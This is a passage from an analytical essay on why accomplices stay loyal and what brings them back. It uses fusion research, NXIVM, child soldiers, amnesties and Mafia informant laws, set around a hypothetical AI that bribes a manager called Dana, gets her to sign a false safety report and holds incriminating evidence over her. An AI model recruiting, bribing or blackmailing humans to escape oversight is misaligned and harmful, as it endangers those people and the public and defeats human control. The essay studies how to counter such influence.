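People had grieved for chatbots before. In 2023, the makers of Replika, the companion app Chail had used, removed erotic role play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. In further studies, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

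Heavy chatbot use tends to go with dependence, but it's hard to tell which causes which. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them decide how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

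These studies are about attachment. An attached person wants the other near, turns to them for comfort and suffers when they are gone. Fusion also involves treating the other's fate as one's own and lending it one's strength. Swann and colleagues think the two overlap considerably but can occur separately. For example, a baby is attached to its mother before it has a sense of self that could fuse with her, and someone can be fused with liberty without seeking comfort from it.

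The #keep4o protests look more like attachment than fusion, since most of the protesters wanted to keep using the model themselves. A clearer sign of fusion would be a user who gave up something important to keep GPT-4o running somewhere, even though she would never talk to it again. Some protesters may have been willing to do that, but we can't tell from the posts how many. The studies of Replika and ChatGPT also didn't measure whether users felt that they and the chatbot made each other strong.

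A person could probably still fuse with an AI. Researchers have reported fusion with political leaders, brands and Cecil, a lion killed by an American trophy hunter. People strongly fused with Cecil were more likely to have donated to a conservation charity nine months later. If people can fuse with a dead lion, they should be able to fuse with a program that remembers personal details about them. But the scale used to measure fusion may sometimes capture little more than strong sympathy, as the Cecil example suggests.

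An AI would have some advantages over a lion as an object of fusion. It can tell people at any hour that it sees them as they see themselves, and this self-verification seems to promote fusion. Men in online communities of "incels", who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, were more fused with the group if they felt that other incels saw them accurately, so meeting in person may not be necessary. Gómez and colleagues say that people cannot form personal ties with things that have no mind, such as brands. But a user who believes, rightly or wrongly, that a chatbot has a mind may feel such ties, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did when he set out to free Gemini from a warehouse. Fused people tend to support violence mainly when they think that the object of their fusion is in danger, and an AI can always say that someone is about to shut it down.

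The AI would also have disadvantages. Swann and colleagues expect people to fuse most readily with something that has a clear, consistent character, but an update can change a chatbot's character overnight. Dana's contact also pretended to be something else for months and paid her, which suggests a business arrangement more than fusion.

Dana's fusion with the AI would be hard to measure. An ordinary user who says "I make the AI strong" is describing a feeling, but Dana has given it a rota and a false safety report, so she may be stating a fact that horrifies her.

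### An offer to someone who is fused

Suppose Dana would gain B by leaving the AI, in peace of mind and freedom, and would suffer F in punishment and disgrace. Her departure would also do the AI some harm, H, and she gives this harm a weight w compared with harm to herself. She leaves if

B > F + wH

Suppose B is 3, F is 8 and H is 5. If Dana is only frightened, w is zero. She stays because B is less than F, but she would leave if a credible promise removed F entirely. If she is fused, she may care about the AI as much as about herself, so w is 1. She would then refuse the same promise, because B is still less than wH, which is 5.

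H depends on what the offer requires her to do. Giving evidence might raise it to 20, because it would expose the AI's other helpers. Quietly ignoring the next request might do only 2 units of harm, and a fused Dana with immunity would then stop, since 3 is more than 2. So she could accept an offer that only required her to stop but reject one that required her to testify.

Fused people may not weigh things up in this way. In one set of experiments, weakly fused participants were more willing to give their lives for five group members than for one, but strongly fused participants were not. Fredman and colleagues retell a story from Sebastian Junger's book *War* about four men in an American bomber crew who had sworn never to abandon one another. When their plane was hit and the pilot ordered everyone to jump, one of the four was trapped. The other three had parachutes but stayed on board,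 although they could not save him.

Fredman and colleagues conclude that bargaining will not work on fused people, based on a 2007 study by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues that examined sacred values and did not measure fusion. The researchers asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that would require them to give up something sacred. Adding money to the deal made many of them angrier and more willing to support violence, whereas a painful symbolic concession from the other side calmed them. If fused allies react similarly, offering them more will make matters worse.

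A refusal does not prove that Dana is fused, because she may not believe the prosecutor. In that case a written guarantee and her own lawyer could change her answer, so the prosecutor should try those before concluding that she is devoted to the AI.

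## Fear of punishment and incriminating evidence

Dana has good reason to be afraid. If she breaks with the AI in month 10, a court may send her to prison for the false report, and perhaps for the technician's death. His family, her colleagues and her neighbours may shun her. The AI may also punish her for leaving by exposing her or paying someone to hurt her.

Removing one of these threats leaves the others in place. A prosecutor can promise not to charge Dana but can't make the technician's mother forgive her, and neither of them can stop the AI from retaliating. Dana may turn down a generous legal offer that she believes because she is still afraid of her neighbours or of the AI.

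### When leaving is worth the risk

Dana's risk also depends on whether the AI wins. Suppose it will either achieve its aims or fail, and let *p* be her estimate of the chance that it succeeds. She then faces four possible outcomes.

| | The AI wins | The AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dana stayed | she gains V | she suffers punishment S |
| Dana left | she loses D | she suffers punishment L |

On average, staying is worth pV − (1 − p)S to her, and leaving is worth −pD − (1 − p)L. Leaving is better when the second figure is larger than the first, which after rearranging gives:

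(1 − p)(S − L) > p(V + D)

The left side is the chance that the AI loses, multiplied by the punishment that leaving would then spare her. The right side is the chance that the AI wins, multiplied by how much worse off leaving would then make her.

Suppose S is 20, V is 0 because the AI has promised her nothing, and D is 30 because it would treat a traitor harshly. If L is also 20, the courts and her neighbours would treat her the same whether she left or stayed. The left side of the condition is then zero, so she stays if she gives the AI any chance at all. If L is 5, the condition becomes 15(1 − p) > 30p, so she leaves when p is below one third. If S then rises to 40, she leaves when p is below about 0.54.

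Tougher sentences for loyal allies can therefore encourage them to leave, but only if those who leave are exempt from the increase. If L had risen to 40 along with S, Dana would again never leave.

Every quantity here is Dana's own estimate, and the AI has an incentive to distort all of them. It can exaggerate its chances of winning, the sentence she would get and how much people would hate her. People also don't calculate their fears precisely, and many would give more weight to a threat from the AI next week than to a trial in three years.

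### Why more guilt does not always bind more tightly

Committing a worse crime can make Dana more or less willing to leave, because it adds to the punishment she faces both if she stays (S) and if she leaves (L). Suppose that after the bribe in month 3, S was 8, L was 2 and D was still 30. She would have left if *p* was below one sixth. Signing the false report raises S to 20. If L rises only to 5, she now leaves when *p* is below one third, so the crime has made her more willing to leave. If L rises to 18, she leaves only when *p* is below one sixteenth.

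Guilt binds an ally to the AI only if it makes returning worse for her by more than it makes staying worse. If it makes both worse by the same amount, S − L is unchanged and so is her decision.

A secret crime is especially likely to have this effect. Suppose the full sentence is 20 and Dana thinks there is a 30% chance that the police will trace the report to her. Her expected punishment for staying, S, is 6. If she confesses and the prosecutor halves her sentence, L is 10, so confessing would leave her worse off, whatever she thinks of the AI's chances. A confession could tempt her only if it brought her sentence below 6. She might prefer to stop quietly, which would not raise her chance of being caught but would not lower her sentence much either.

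### Burned bridges

A leader who wants to keep followers from leaving should therefore make it hard for them to return. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, made this point in his diary on 2 March 1943, a month after the German defeat at Stalingrad, following a talk with Hermann Göring about what would happen to them if Germany lost. He wrote that they were so deeply committed on the "Jewish question" that they could no longer get out, and that this was a good thing, because a movement and a people that had burned their bridges fought harder than those who could still retreat.

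The entry shows that a leader understood the mechanism and welcomed it, but it is much weaker evidence that the mechanism worked on anyone else. German soldiers fought on for two more years, but many were terrified of the Red Army, and military courts had thousands of deserters executed. Soldiers also fought hard against the Americans and British, from whom they had less to fear. That might reflect a guilty conscience, but it might also reflect habit, patriotism or loyalty to comrades. Nobody can say how much of their persistence came from knowing about the murder of the Jews.

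In the autumn of 1943, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin issued a declaration from the Moscow conference on German atrocities. They promised to pursue the perpetrators to the ends of the earth, and warned those who had not yet shed innocent blood not to join the guilty. The warning gave soldiers a reason not to start killing civilians, but it gave those who had already killed some no reason to stop.

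### When further crimes cost nothing

The economist George Stigler analysed this problem in 1970, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the law punishes theft as severely as murder, a thief faces no heavier punishment for killing a witness. To discourage the worse crime, penalties have to keep rising with the harm, a principle Stigler called marginal deterrence. Montesquieu had made a similar argument in 1748, comparing Russia and China without having visited either country. He claimed that robbers in Russia always murdered their victims because the penalty was the same either way, while robbers in China, where murder was punished more severely, left theirs alive.

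Better evidence comes from California, which in 1994 began imposing sentences of 25 years to life for a third felony conviction, even if the felony was fairly minor. Radha Iyengar found in a 2008 working paper that people with two earlier convictions committed fewer crimes after the change, but that those who still offended were more likely to commit violent ones. The severe penalty seems to have deterred some people but left the rest with one less reason to avoid violence.

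If Dana already expects the maximum sentence for the technician's death, refusing to sign a second false report would save her no time in prison and might anger the AI. With less reason to refuse, she would be a more useful ally, even if the expected sentence had no effect on whether she left. She may still refuse because she doesn't want to kill anyone else. A court could restore the legal reason to refuse by treating what she does from now on separately from what she has already done.

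### Evidence as a hostage

Members who return may face legal punishment. A leader can give them more reason to fear returning by holding damaging evidence about them and threatening to release it, which makes the evidence an incriminating hostage.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to an act he could be blackmailed over or, if he had none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper. Each could then expose the other, so the kidnapper could safely let the victim go.

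The victim in this story wants to be bound, because otherwise nobody would trust him. The sociologist Diego Gambetta describes the same thing among criminals in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). Criminals can't sue a partner who cheats them, so they sometimes make themselves trustworthy by telling others things that could send them to prison. Gambetta also discusses crime as a credential. A gang may ask a newcomer to commit a serious offence because an undercover police officer would refuse.

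A gang can use a member's crime as a credential, to learn whether he was already reliable, or as a hostage, to keep him in the gang when he might otherwise leave. An observer could easily confuse the two uses.

In the condition for leaving, a hostage adds a cost K that Dana pays as soon as she leaves, whoever wins in the end:

(1 − p)(S − L) > p(V + D) + K

With S at 20, L at 5, D at 30 and V at 0, and no incriminating evidence against her, the ally leaves when *p*, the leader's chance of winning, is below one third. If the leader would release evidence when she left, and the harm to her, K, is 6, she leaves only when *p* is below one fifth. If K is 15, she never leaves. Violence against deserters works in the same way, because the leader can use it without winning first.

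The AI has had a hostage of this kind since month 3, when Dana took its money. But using it would be costly. If the AI sends the police its messages to her, it also tells them that someone was bribing data-centre managers, and they will want to know who. Once it has released the evidence it can no longer threaten her with it, and she has little left to lose by telling the police everything she knows. A leader may carry out the threat anyway, to frighten other members. (An AI might also be able to watch its allies and retaliate more cheaply than a human leader could.)

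The hostage may even give Dana a reason to leave early. If investigators would find the messages on the AI's servers after its defeat, the messages also raise S. She could also destroy the hostage's value by confessing first, but she would then face the punishment L.

### The collateral in NXIVM

The best-documented recent case is NXIVM, a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. Around 2015, its leader, Keith Raniere, created a secret group of women within it, called DOS, in which "masters" commanded "slaves". Before a woman could learn what the group was, she had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs, a letter accusing a relative (sometimes falsely) of a terrible crime, or a claim on her property. Members had to keep supplying more, and understood that the group might release it all if they left or talked. Many were told that only women ran DOS, and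 did not know that the brand they received near the hip contained Raniere's initials.

Several women testified that the collateral kept them obedient for a time, including in sexual matters, but it did not work on everyone. Sarah Edmondson, a Canadian actress who had recruited many people to NXIVM, left in 2017 after she was branded, and she told her story to the *New York Times* even though the group held collateral on her. Other women also came forward. Mexican police arrested Raniere in March 2018. A Brooklyn jury convicted him of sex trafficking, racketeering and other crimes in June 2019, and a judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison in 2020.

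The scheme failed partly because the group kept demanding more. Each new demand made staying worse, while the threatened exposure remained much the same. Once the case was public, releasing the collateral would also have helped to prove extortion. The collateral was meant to silence the women, but prosecutors used it as evidence that they had been coerced, and it helped to convict Raniere.

Lauren Salzman's case is closer to Dana's than Edmondson's is. She was one of the women directly below Raniere, commanded slaves of her own, and had committed crimes for him. After her arrest she pleaded guilty and testified against him at length. By then she faced prison if she stayed loyal and could hope for a shorter sentence if she cooperated. A judge eventually gave her probation. But fear does not explain everyone who stayed. A few members of DOS defended Raniere publicly after his conviction, when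 he could no longer punish them for leaving.

Most of the collateral was shameful rather than criminal, and the women gave it at the beginning, not in return for anything they had done. The case is good evidence that damaging material can control people for months or years, and that this control can fail suddenly when one of them decides to speak. It is weaker evidence about people who are hiding a death.

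### Atrocities forced on recruits

Some armed groups go further and force recruits to commit crimes that their families may not forgive. Human Rights Watch, which has collected testimony from former child soldiers, reports that commanders have made children take part in atrocities against relatives and neighbours so that they could not go home. In Angola, the rebel group UNITA made children help to execute captured runaways, including their own relatives. In Uganda, a rebel group called the Lord's Resistance Army abducted a 16-year-old girl and ordered her and other captives to kill a boy from her village with a stick. When she refused, the rebels pointed a gun at her. They told her afterwards that the captives had to do it "so we would not fear death and so we would not try to escape".

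Such killings may be meant to cut off the way home, but they also show recruits what happens to deserters and accustom them to violence. A boy told Human Rights Watch that Colombian paramilitaries had ordered him to kill his best friend as a test of whether they could trust him. The test was a poor one, because they would have killed him if he had refused, so obeying would show only that he wanted to live. In Liberia, according to a social worker, armed groups forced boys to kill or rape as an initiation, supposedly to prove that they were brave enough to be soldiers. If these children stayed, it may have been because they feared execution, and their own crimes may have given them little further reason to stay.

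### A model of the recruit who could run

Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, ask why rebel leaders so often abduct children, who are usually worse fighters than adults. In their model, a leader sees whether a raid succeeds but not how hard a recruit tried. He therefore gives the recruit one payoff, G, after a success and another, B, after a failure, and either may be a reward or a punishment. The recruit chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1. For an adult, *a* is also the chance of success, and the effort costs him *a*². He stays only if

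aG + (1 − a)B − a² ≥ U

where U is what he expects from life outside the group. It covers his chances of earning a living and of escaping alive, as well as anything the leader has led him to believe about the world outside.

The recruit does best by choosing *a* = (G − B)/2, so only the gap between the two payoffs affects his effort. If the leader pays 1 for success and nothing for failure, the recruit makes an effort of 0.5, and his expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. If the leader instead pays nothing for success and punishes failure with a loss of 1, the recruit makes the same effort, but his expected payoff is −0.5 − 0.25, or −0.75. He will accept this only if he thinks life outside is at least as bad.

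A leader who rules by punishment therefore needs recruits who believe that they have nowhere to go. Forcing a boy to kill a neighbour, or telling him that his village will never take him back, lowers U, the value he expects from life outside the group. Children are less likely to succeed at a given task, so in the model a leader prefers them only if they are easier to indoctrinate than adults or expect less from life outside. He is also more likely to abduct them if he loses little by punishing recruits. Data on 40 African rebel groups loosely fit this last prediction. Groups with money from a foreign government were about 40 percentage points more likely to recruit children by force, perhaps because they could do without the support of local people. But the researchers had to code much of this from patchy reports.

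### What happened to the LRA's captives

Beber and Blattman also draw on a survey in northern Uganda of 1,360 young people, 688 of whom the LRA had abducted. About 12% of the abductees said that the rebels had forced them to kill a relative or close friend, 26% to harm or kill a civilian, and 23% to desecrate a corpse, a serious taboo there. Only 5% had ever received a material reward. Commanders told recruits who had killed that their communities would exile them, and told others that the rebels would track down anyone who escaped. Kony banned radios when the government offered an amnesty.

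The survey largely avoids one form of selection bias. Raiding parties took almost anyone they found of the right age, so a family's wealth or education did not predict who was abducted, although it did predict who joined a government militia.

But the survey doesn't show that the forced crimes kept anyone there. Younger captives were more likely to have been forced to harm a relative, and they stayed longer. Those taken at 11 to 13 stayed about a year, and those taken in their mid-twenties about four and a half months. However, younger captives were also easier to indoctrinate and less likely to know where they were, and either could explain the longer stays. A better test would take captives of the same age, abducted in the same year and district, and compare those the rebels made kill in their first few days with those they didn't. Looking only at the first few days matters because captives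 who stayed longer had more chances to be forced to kill. Even then, commanders might have chosen the children who seemed most likely to run.

Roughly 82% of all abductees eventually escaped and survived, including some whom the rebels had forced to kill, so the forced crimes did not make escape unthinkable. Some of the escapees' accounts fit the condition for leaving quite well. One man had believed his commanders' repeated claims that the rebels would win, and began to think of escape when he saw that years of fighting had achieved nothing. Another noticed that everyone abducted before him had already escaped. Each departure can lower the remaining members' estimate of *p*, so a leader has good reason to hide departures.

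Peel (2015), in *Abduction, Rebellion and Reprieve*, disputes the idea that terror kept recruits in the LRA. In interviews with 20 former members, all of them abducted, she found that threats and a belief in spirits discouraged escape, but that people stayed largely because rank gave them respect, power and wives that civilian life could not offer. She set out to study captives who embraced rebel life, so her interviews are weak evidence about the many who ran away within weeks. They do suggest that a leader who has frightened people into staying may later be able to keep them with rewards. Dana's promotion, if the AI helped her get it, could work the same way.

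### Whether the victims' community takes people back

In at least one war, former fighters risked being rejected at home. Humphreys and Weinstein (2007) found that in Sierra Leone, having served in a unit that abused civilians was the strongest predictor of a former fighter's difficulty in being accepted again.

However, this describes the unit, not what each fighter did. A man who harmed nobody may have found his neighbours hostile because of what his comrades had done. If neighbours judge every fighter by his unit, belonging to it is what makes his return difficult, and his own crimes add little to that difficulty. Refusing to take part in an atrocity would not have made his return any easier. The finding also concerns people who had already come back, so it doesn't show that anyone stayed in the war for fear of rejection.

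Beber and Blattman say that LRA commanders in Uganda exaggerated when they told captives that only punishment, death or exile awaited them. Jeannie Annan, Blattman and two colleagues reported in 2011 that most women who returned from armed groups there were accepted socially, although those who had experienced more violence had more difficulties. Many families had lost children to the LRA's raids and knew that it had given the captives no choice.

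Dana took money, and nobody pointed a gun at her when she signed the report, so her neighbours may judge her more harshly than Ugandan villagers judged an abducted child. The technician's family may never forgive her. Immunity would not protect her from this, and testifying in open court would make it worse, because everyone would learn what she had done. Suppose L is 17, of which 12 is prison and 5 is the anger of people she knows. Immunity reduces L to 5, so she would leave if *p* were below one third, rather than below about 0.09. To reduce L further, someone would have to find out whether the people around her could bear to live near her again. A lawyer can tell Dana roughly what sentence to expect, but on this question she has only her own guess and whatever the AI tells her.

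## What has brought complicit people back

The following five men had far more on their consciences than Dana, yet each turned against the cause he had killed for, so guilt does not always bind people.

### Five men who turned

Arthur Nebe ran the German criminal police. For several months in 1941 he also commanded Einsatzgruppe B, a killing unit that followed the army into Belarus and reported killing about 45,000 people under him, mostly Jews. By July 1944 he had joined the plot to kill Hitler and agreed to supply detectives to arrest other Nazi leaders. The bomb failed to kill Hitler, and the regime caught Nebe and hanged him in March 1945. Germany was plainly losing by 1944, which gave him a reason to change sides. But he had been passing information to Hitler's opponents since 1938, three years before the massacres, so his opposition did not begin as repentance for them. He also kept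 serving the regime while he helped its opponents. As late as the spring of 1944, he helped choose which recaptured Allied airmen the Gestapo would shoot after the "Great Escape".

In 1942 Karl Wolff, an SS general, helped find the trains that took Jews from Warsaw to Treblinka. In early 1945, as the senior SS officer in Italy, he secretly met Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief in Switzerland, and the German forces in Italy surrendered on 2 May. Wolff could see that the war was lost, and he still had something to offer. He escaped trial at Nuremberg, apparently with Dulles's help, but in 1964 a Munich court convicted him of complicity in the murder of 300,000 people. He stopped and cooperated, but never convincingly repudiated the Nazi cause.

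Ikuo Hayashi was a heart surgeon and a member of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. He punctured bags of sarin on one of the trains, and two station workers died after clearing them away. Police arrested him in April on a lesser charge, and in May he voluntarily told them about the attack. He said he could not stop thinking about the station workers, who had died doing their duty while he, a doctor, had killed them. He repudiated the sect's leader and testified against him. Prosecutors did not ask for the death penalty, and he received a life sentence, while the other four men who had released the gas were hanged.

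In 1992, the Sicilian mafioso Giovanni Brusca set off the bomb that killed the judge Giovanni Falcone, Falcone's wife and three bodyguards. He also ordered the murder of a boy whose father had informed on the Mafia. He began to talk only after police caught him in 1996 and he faced life in prison. His early statements included lies, and the authorities did not formally accept him as a cooperating witness until 2000. He left prison in 2021, after 25 years. He has asked for forgiveness, but someone in his position would do so whether or not he meant it.

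Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army when his unit received orders to shoot busloads of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. He objected, and the others told him that he could line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He thought he had killed about 70 people that day, but when an officer asked for volunteers to kill some 500 more men in a nearby hall, he refused. In March 1996 he told his story to foreign journalists. The war crimes tribunal in The Hague, which had not been looking for him, eventually sentenced him to five years. He condemned the killings and testified against his superiors. He had reasons besides conscience to talk, because a fellow soldier had nearly shot him dead after the massacre and he believed that others in the unit still wanted to kill him.

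Defeat or arrest had changed the prospects of four of these men before they turned, and Erdemović had come to fear his own side. Remorse seems to have mattered for Hayashi and Erdemović, though neither came forward at once.

Such stories suffer from survivorship bias. They are well known because these men turned, while people who never leave a cause seldom give interviews, and many die serving it. Nine out of ten returning rebels may say they missed their families, but that doesn't explain why they returned if the same share of those who stayed missed theirs too. Better evidence comes from comparing places or periods in which people had an offer with those without one.

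### Uganda's amnesty

In 2000 Uganda's parliament passed an Amnesty Act, which let rebels return without prosecution if they gave up their weapons and renounced the rebellion. A commission issued certificates and was supposed to help people resettle and learn a trade. *The End of Amnesty in Uganda* (Agger, 2012) reports that 26,288 people from 29 rebel groups had received amnesty by May 2012, including 12,971 from the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). One former LRA rebel told Agger that his commanders had said returnees would be killed. He said he found the courage to escape when he heard that people were going home under the amnesty and surviving.

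These totals don't show how many people came back because of the amnesty, since many captives ran away as soon as they could and would have done so without it. Agger's report also came from the Enough Project, an American campaign group that wanted the amnesty to continue.

In May 2012 the interior minister removed the part of the Act that granted amnesty, reportedly under pressure from donor countries and senior Ugandan lawyers who thought the amnesty protected war criminals. Agger expected defections to fall sharply. The government restored the amnesty a year later. The interruption is a poor test of his prediction because the LRA had shrunk to about 300 armed fighters scattered over three countries, and the military pressure on them and the campaign to persuade them to defect were also changing.

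The lapse may have done more lasting harm to the credibility of the amnesty promise. Agger reports that the director of public prosecutions asked the commission for the files of people who already had amnesty. Commanders still in the bush also could not have known from the Act how the courts would treat them. Ugandan soldiers captured Thomas Kwoyelo, a mid-level LRA commander, in 2009, and he applied for amnesty but never received it. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that he was entitled to it, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that he was not, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

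### What victims and international law allow

Amnesty can also deny victims the chance to see the people who harmed them stand trial. In northern Uganda most people seem to have accepted this. Agger cites a 2011 survey in which 98% of respondents wanted to keep the amnesty law, and most of the 60 people he interviewed agreed. Their main reason was that the LRA had abducted its fighters. Many thought volunteers should face trial, and they also wanted compensation for their losses and the truth from returnees.

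After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted amnesty only to people who fully disclosed crimes they had committed for political reasons. It approved 849 of roughly 7,100 applications. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died after police beat him in custody, and others argued in court that this took away their right to justice, but they lost. The state then prosecuted very few of the people who had not applied, and as a result many of those who kept quiet did better than those who confessed.

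International law also limits amnesties. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions urges governments to grant the broadest possible amnesty when a civil war ends. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as covering people who only took part in the fighting, not anyone suspected of war crimes. When Sierra Leone gave its rebels a blanket amnesty in 1999, the UN envoy added a note to his signature saying that the UN did not recognise it for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. UN policy now forbids officials to endorse amnesties for such crimes. No treaty bans amnesties outright, and lawyers still disagree about how far governments must prosecute after a civil war. A false safety report that leads to a death is a grave crime, but it would not normally be one of the crimes these limits cover.

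### Why governments still forgive atrocities

Despite these rules, governments have kept granting amnesties for atrocities. Prosecutions abroad may be one reason. Many rebel groups keep bases in neighbouring countries, where their leaders used to be reasonably safe. This began to change around 1998, when states agreed to create the International Criminal Court (ICC) and British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet at the request of a Spanish judge. Rebels who can no longer hide abroad have more reason to bargain for a safe return.

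Data on conflicts from 1946 to 2014 fit this explanation. For rebel groups with bases abroad, the estimated chance of an amnesty covering serious crimes rose from about 9% before 1998 to 28% afterwards. For groups without such bases, it fell from about 18% to 6%. Among groups with foreign bases, the chance was about 1% a year where the ICC was not active in the host country and more than 20% where it was most active. This is only a correlation, and groups that fight from abroad differ from others in many ways. The Chadian rebel leader Mahamat Nouri is a possible example. French police arrested him in 2019 for alleged crimes against humanity, and he later went home under a 2022 peace agreement that included an amnesty.

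Complicit people leave when staying looks worse to them than returning. Foreign prosecutors make staying worse, and an amnesty makes returning safer, though it matters little to someone who expects no punishment anyway.

Amnesties for rebels have helped to keep the peace when governments granted them after the fighting had ended, according to the political scientist Geoff Dancy's 2018 study of 297 amnesties from 1946 to 2010. They worked better as part of a peace agreement. Amnesties for serious abuses had no visible effect on peace, good or bad, which is mildly reassuring given critics' fear that forgiving rebels will lead to more violence.

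Individuals may reoffend even if the war doesn't resume. Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio compared a survey of former fighters in Colombia with police records. Those who returned to crime or to armed groups tended to have antisocial personality traits, weak family ties and little schooling, and to live near criminal gangs. So whether a pardoned person reoffends seems to depend partly on where and with whom he lives afterwards. These fighters had all entered a government programme, and the police records omit anyone who reoffended without being caught.

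### The voice on the radio

Fighters can accept an amnesty only if they have heard of it and believe it. From the early 2000s, radio stations in northern Uganda broadcast appeals to LRA members to come home. Mothers told their sons they would be welcome, former rebels described their new lives, and announcers explained where and how to surrender safely. After 2008, when the LRA scattered across neighbouring countries, the UN and an American charity helped spread these broadcasts.

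Stations may have chosen to broadcast where the violence was worst or was already ending, so simply comparing places with and without the messages would be misleading. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) instead used differences in reception caused by terrain. Hills obstruct FM signals, so one valley may hear a station while another at the same distance does not, for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and followed each from 2008 to 2015, while 19 stations broadcast the appeals. They measured how violence and defections changed in each square as its exposure to the messages changed. When they repeated the analysis with imaginary stations placed at random, they found no effect.

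The broadcasts led to 297 of the 2,073 returns recorded in those years (about 14%) and prevented some 1,151 deaths, according to *Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published results. Another twenty minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with soldiers by 1%. In an earlier draft of the paper, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2018) credited the radio with 520 returns, so the total depends a good deal on how it is calculated. They also found that a few minutes of messages a day had almost no effect, while more than an hour raised returns by about 6%.

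I would put more weight on this study than on what the returnees said about themselves. In a survey reported in the same draft, 67% of former fighters in Congo said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to leave, but the survey could not include anyone who heard the broadcasts and stayed. Comparing squares avoids that problem because it relies on counts of who came out and where.

The messages gave fighters new information about the amnesty and also made them homesick. The study could not separate these effects, so it is unclear what in the messages worked. The speaker also mattered, since a former comrade who is alive and free is evidence that the offer is real. Researchers writing for Good Authority, a political science website, report that messages worked best when they addressed particular commanders. A fighter may believe in an amnesty and still distrust the people who would have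 to honour it. The researchers also report that some recent escapees said they had preferred to surrender to American soldiers because they feared the Ugandan authorities.

One prominent exception can undermine such a campaign. Dominic Ongwen, whom the LRA had abducted as a boy and who became a commander, surrendered in January 2015 and recorded an appeal to his former comrades. But the ICC had been seeking him for years and soon detained him in The Hague. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could one of Kony's abductees trigger his downfall?* urged broadcasters to explain that his case was unique. The court sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2021, and fighters still in the bush might reasonably have given that more weight than the explanation.

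Some people stayed violent after leaving the LRA. *Lord's Resistance Army Culture Provides Opening to Prevent Attacks* (Matheson, 2022) describes former members who robbed villages instead of going home, because they expected hostility there. Armand and colleagues found that the group itself also looted more as it lost members, apparently to survive.

### Bargaining with the Mafia

An amnesty applies to everyone in a certain group, but Italy has also bargained with offenders one at a time, beginning with terrorists. Laws of the early 1980s cut the sentences of those who helped the police. A 1987 law gave smaller reductions to those who renounced armed struggle without informing on anyone, so a prisoner who could not bear to betray his friends could still be rewarded for breaking with the cause.

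Parliament hesitated to make similar offers to the Mafia. Vigna (2005), then Italy's chief anti-Mafia prosecutor, explains in *The protection of witnesses and collaborators of justice* that many people could imagine a terrorist repenting after a crisis of belief, but not a mafioso. They also feared that gangsters would use the courts to settle scores with rivals. The law eventually came in 1991, and it offered shorter sentences to those who talked and protection for them and their families, largely without asking whether they were sorry.

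Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2014), in *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, modelled the choice facing a low-ranking member, or soldier, once an investigation begins. Let S be his full sentence and c his chance of conviction if he keeps silent. T is what the trial itself would cost him in dread and disgrace, and X is the harm he expects from the Mafia if he talks. The law removes a share r of the sentence in return for his evidence. In this notation, he talks if

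(1 − r)S + X < cS + T

Suppose S is 20, c is one half, T is 2 and X is 8. His expected loss from silence is then 12, so he talks only if the law cuts his sentence by more than 80%. If bodyguards and a new home for his family reduce X to 3, a cut of just over 55% is enough. But a reduced sentence is worth little to a man who doesn't expect to be convicted. If the Mafia has bribed so many officials that his chance of conviction is only one in ten, his expected loss from silence falls to 4. With X at 8, even complete immunity would not persuade him, and the state would have to pay him as well.

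The model also accounts for the objection that leniency encourages crime. A recruit who knows he can avoid prison by testifying runs less risk by joining, so his boss can hire him for less. But the recruit is also more likely to testify against the boss. If the state chooses r well, this risk outweighs what the boss saves on pay, and he commits fewer crimes. If the reduction is too generous, he could commit more.

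Italy's experience is broadly encouraging. An earlier version of the paper, Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2009), shows that Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991 and had fallen to 119 by 2007. Crime was not falling everywhere, since robberies of banks and post offices rose during the 1990s, as did murders in regions with little Mafia activity. Prosecutions for Mafia membership also increased relative to the number of cases police reported. In the four southern regions where the Mafia was strongest, this ratio grew about four times as fast as the same ratio for ordinary criminal gangs.

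The fall in murders could have other causes, though. The same package of laws also brought harsher sentences for Mafia crimes. After the Mafia killed Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in 1992, the government sent soldiers to Sicily and isolated Mafia bosses in prison. Murders also fell steeply in Reggio Calabria, where a war between clans of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, ended in 1991. Few 'Ndrangheta members had become informers, so the peace probably saved more lives there than the new law did.

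Acconcia and colleagues attribute the scarcity of 'Ndrangheta informants to the group's recruitment of blood relatives. At the end of 2008, only about 100 of the 833 people in the protection programme had informed on the 'Ndrangheta. But the paper's figures also show that far fewer people had been convicted in Calabria than in Sicily or Campania.

| Criminal group (region) | Informants under protection, end of 2008 | People convicted of Mafia membership in the region, 1982–2001 | Informants per 100 convictions |
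|---|---|---|---|
| Camorra (Campania) | 294 | 1,722 | 17 |
| 'Ndrangheta (Calabria) | 101 | 547 | 18 |
| Sacra Corona Unita (Puglia) | 95 | 676 | 14 |
| Sicilian Mafia (Sicily) | 239 | 2,124 | 11 |

By this rough measure, the 'Ndrangheta produced informants at least as readily as the others. The figures are therefore weak support for the idea that family ties keep people silent. They do not refute it, since there may have been few convictions in Calabria because so few people talked.

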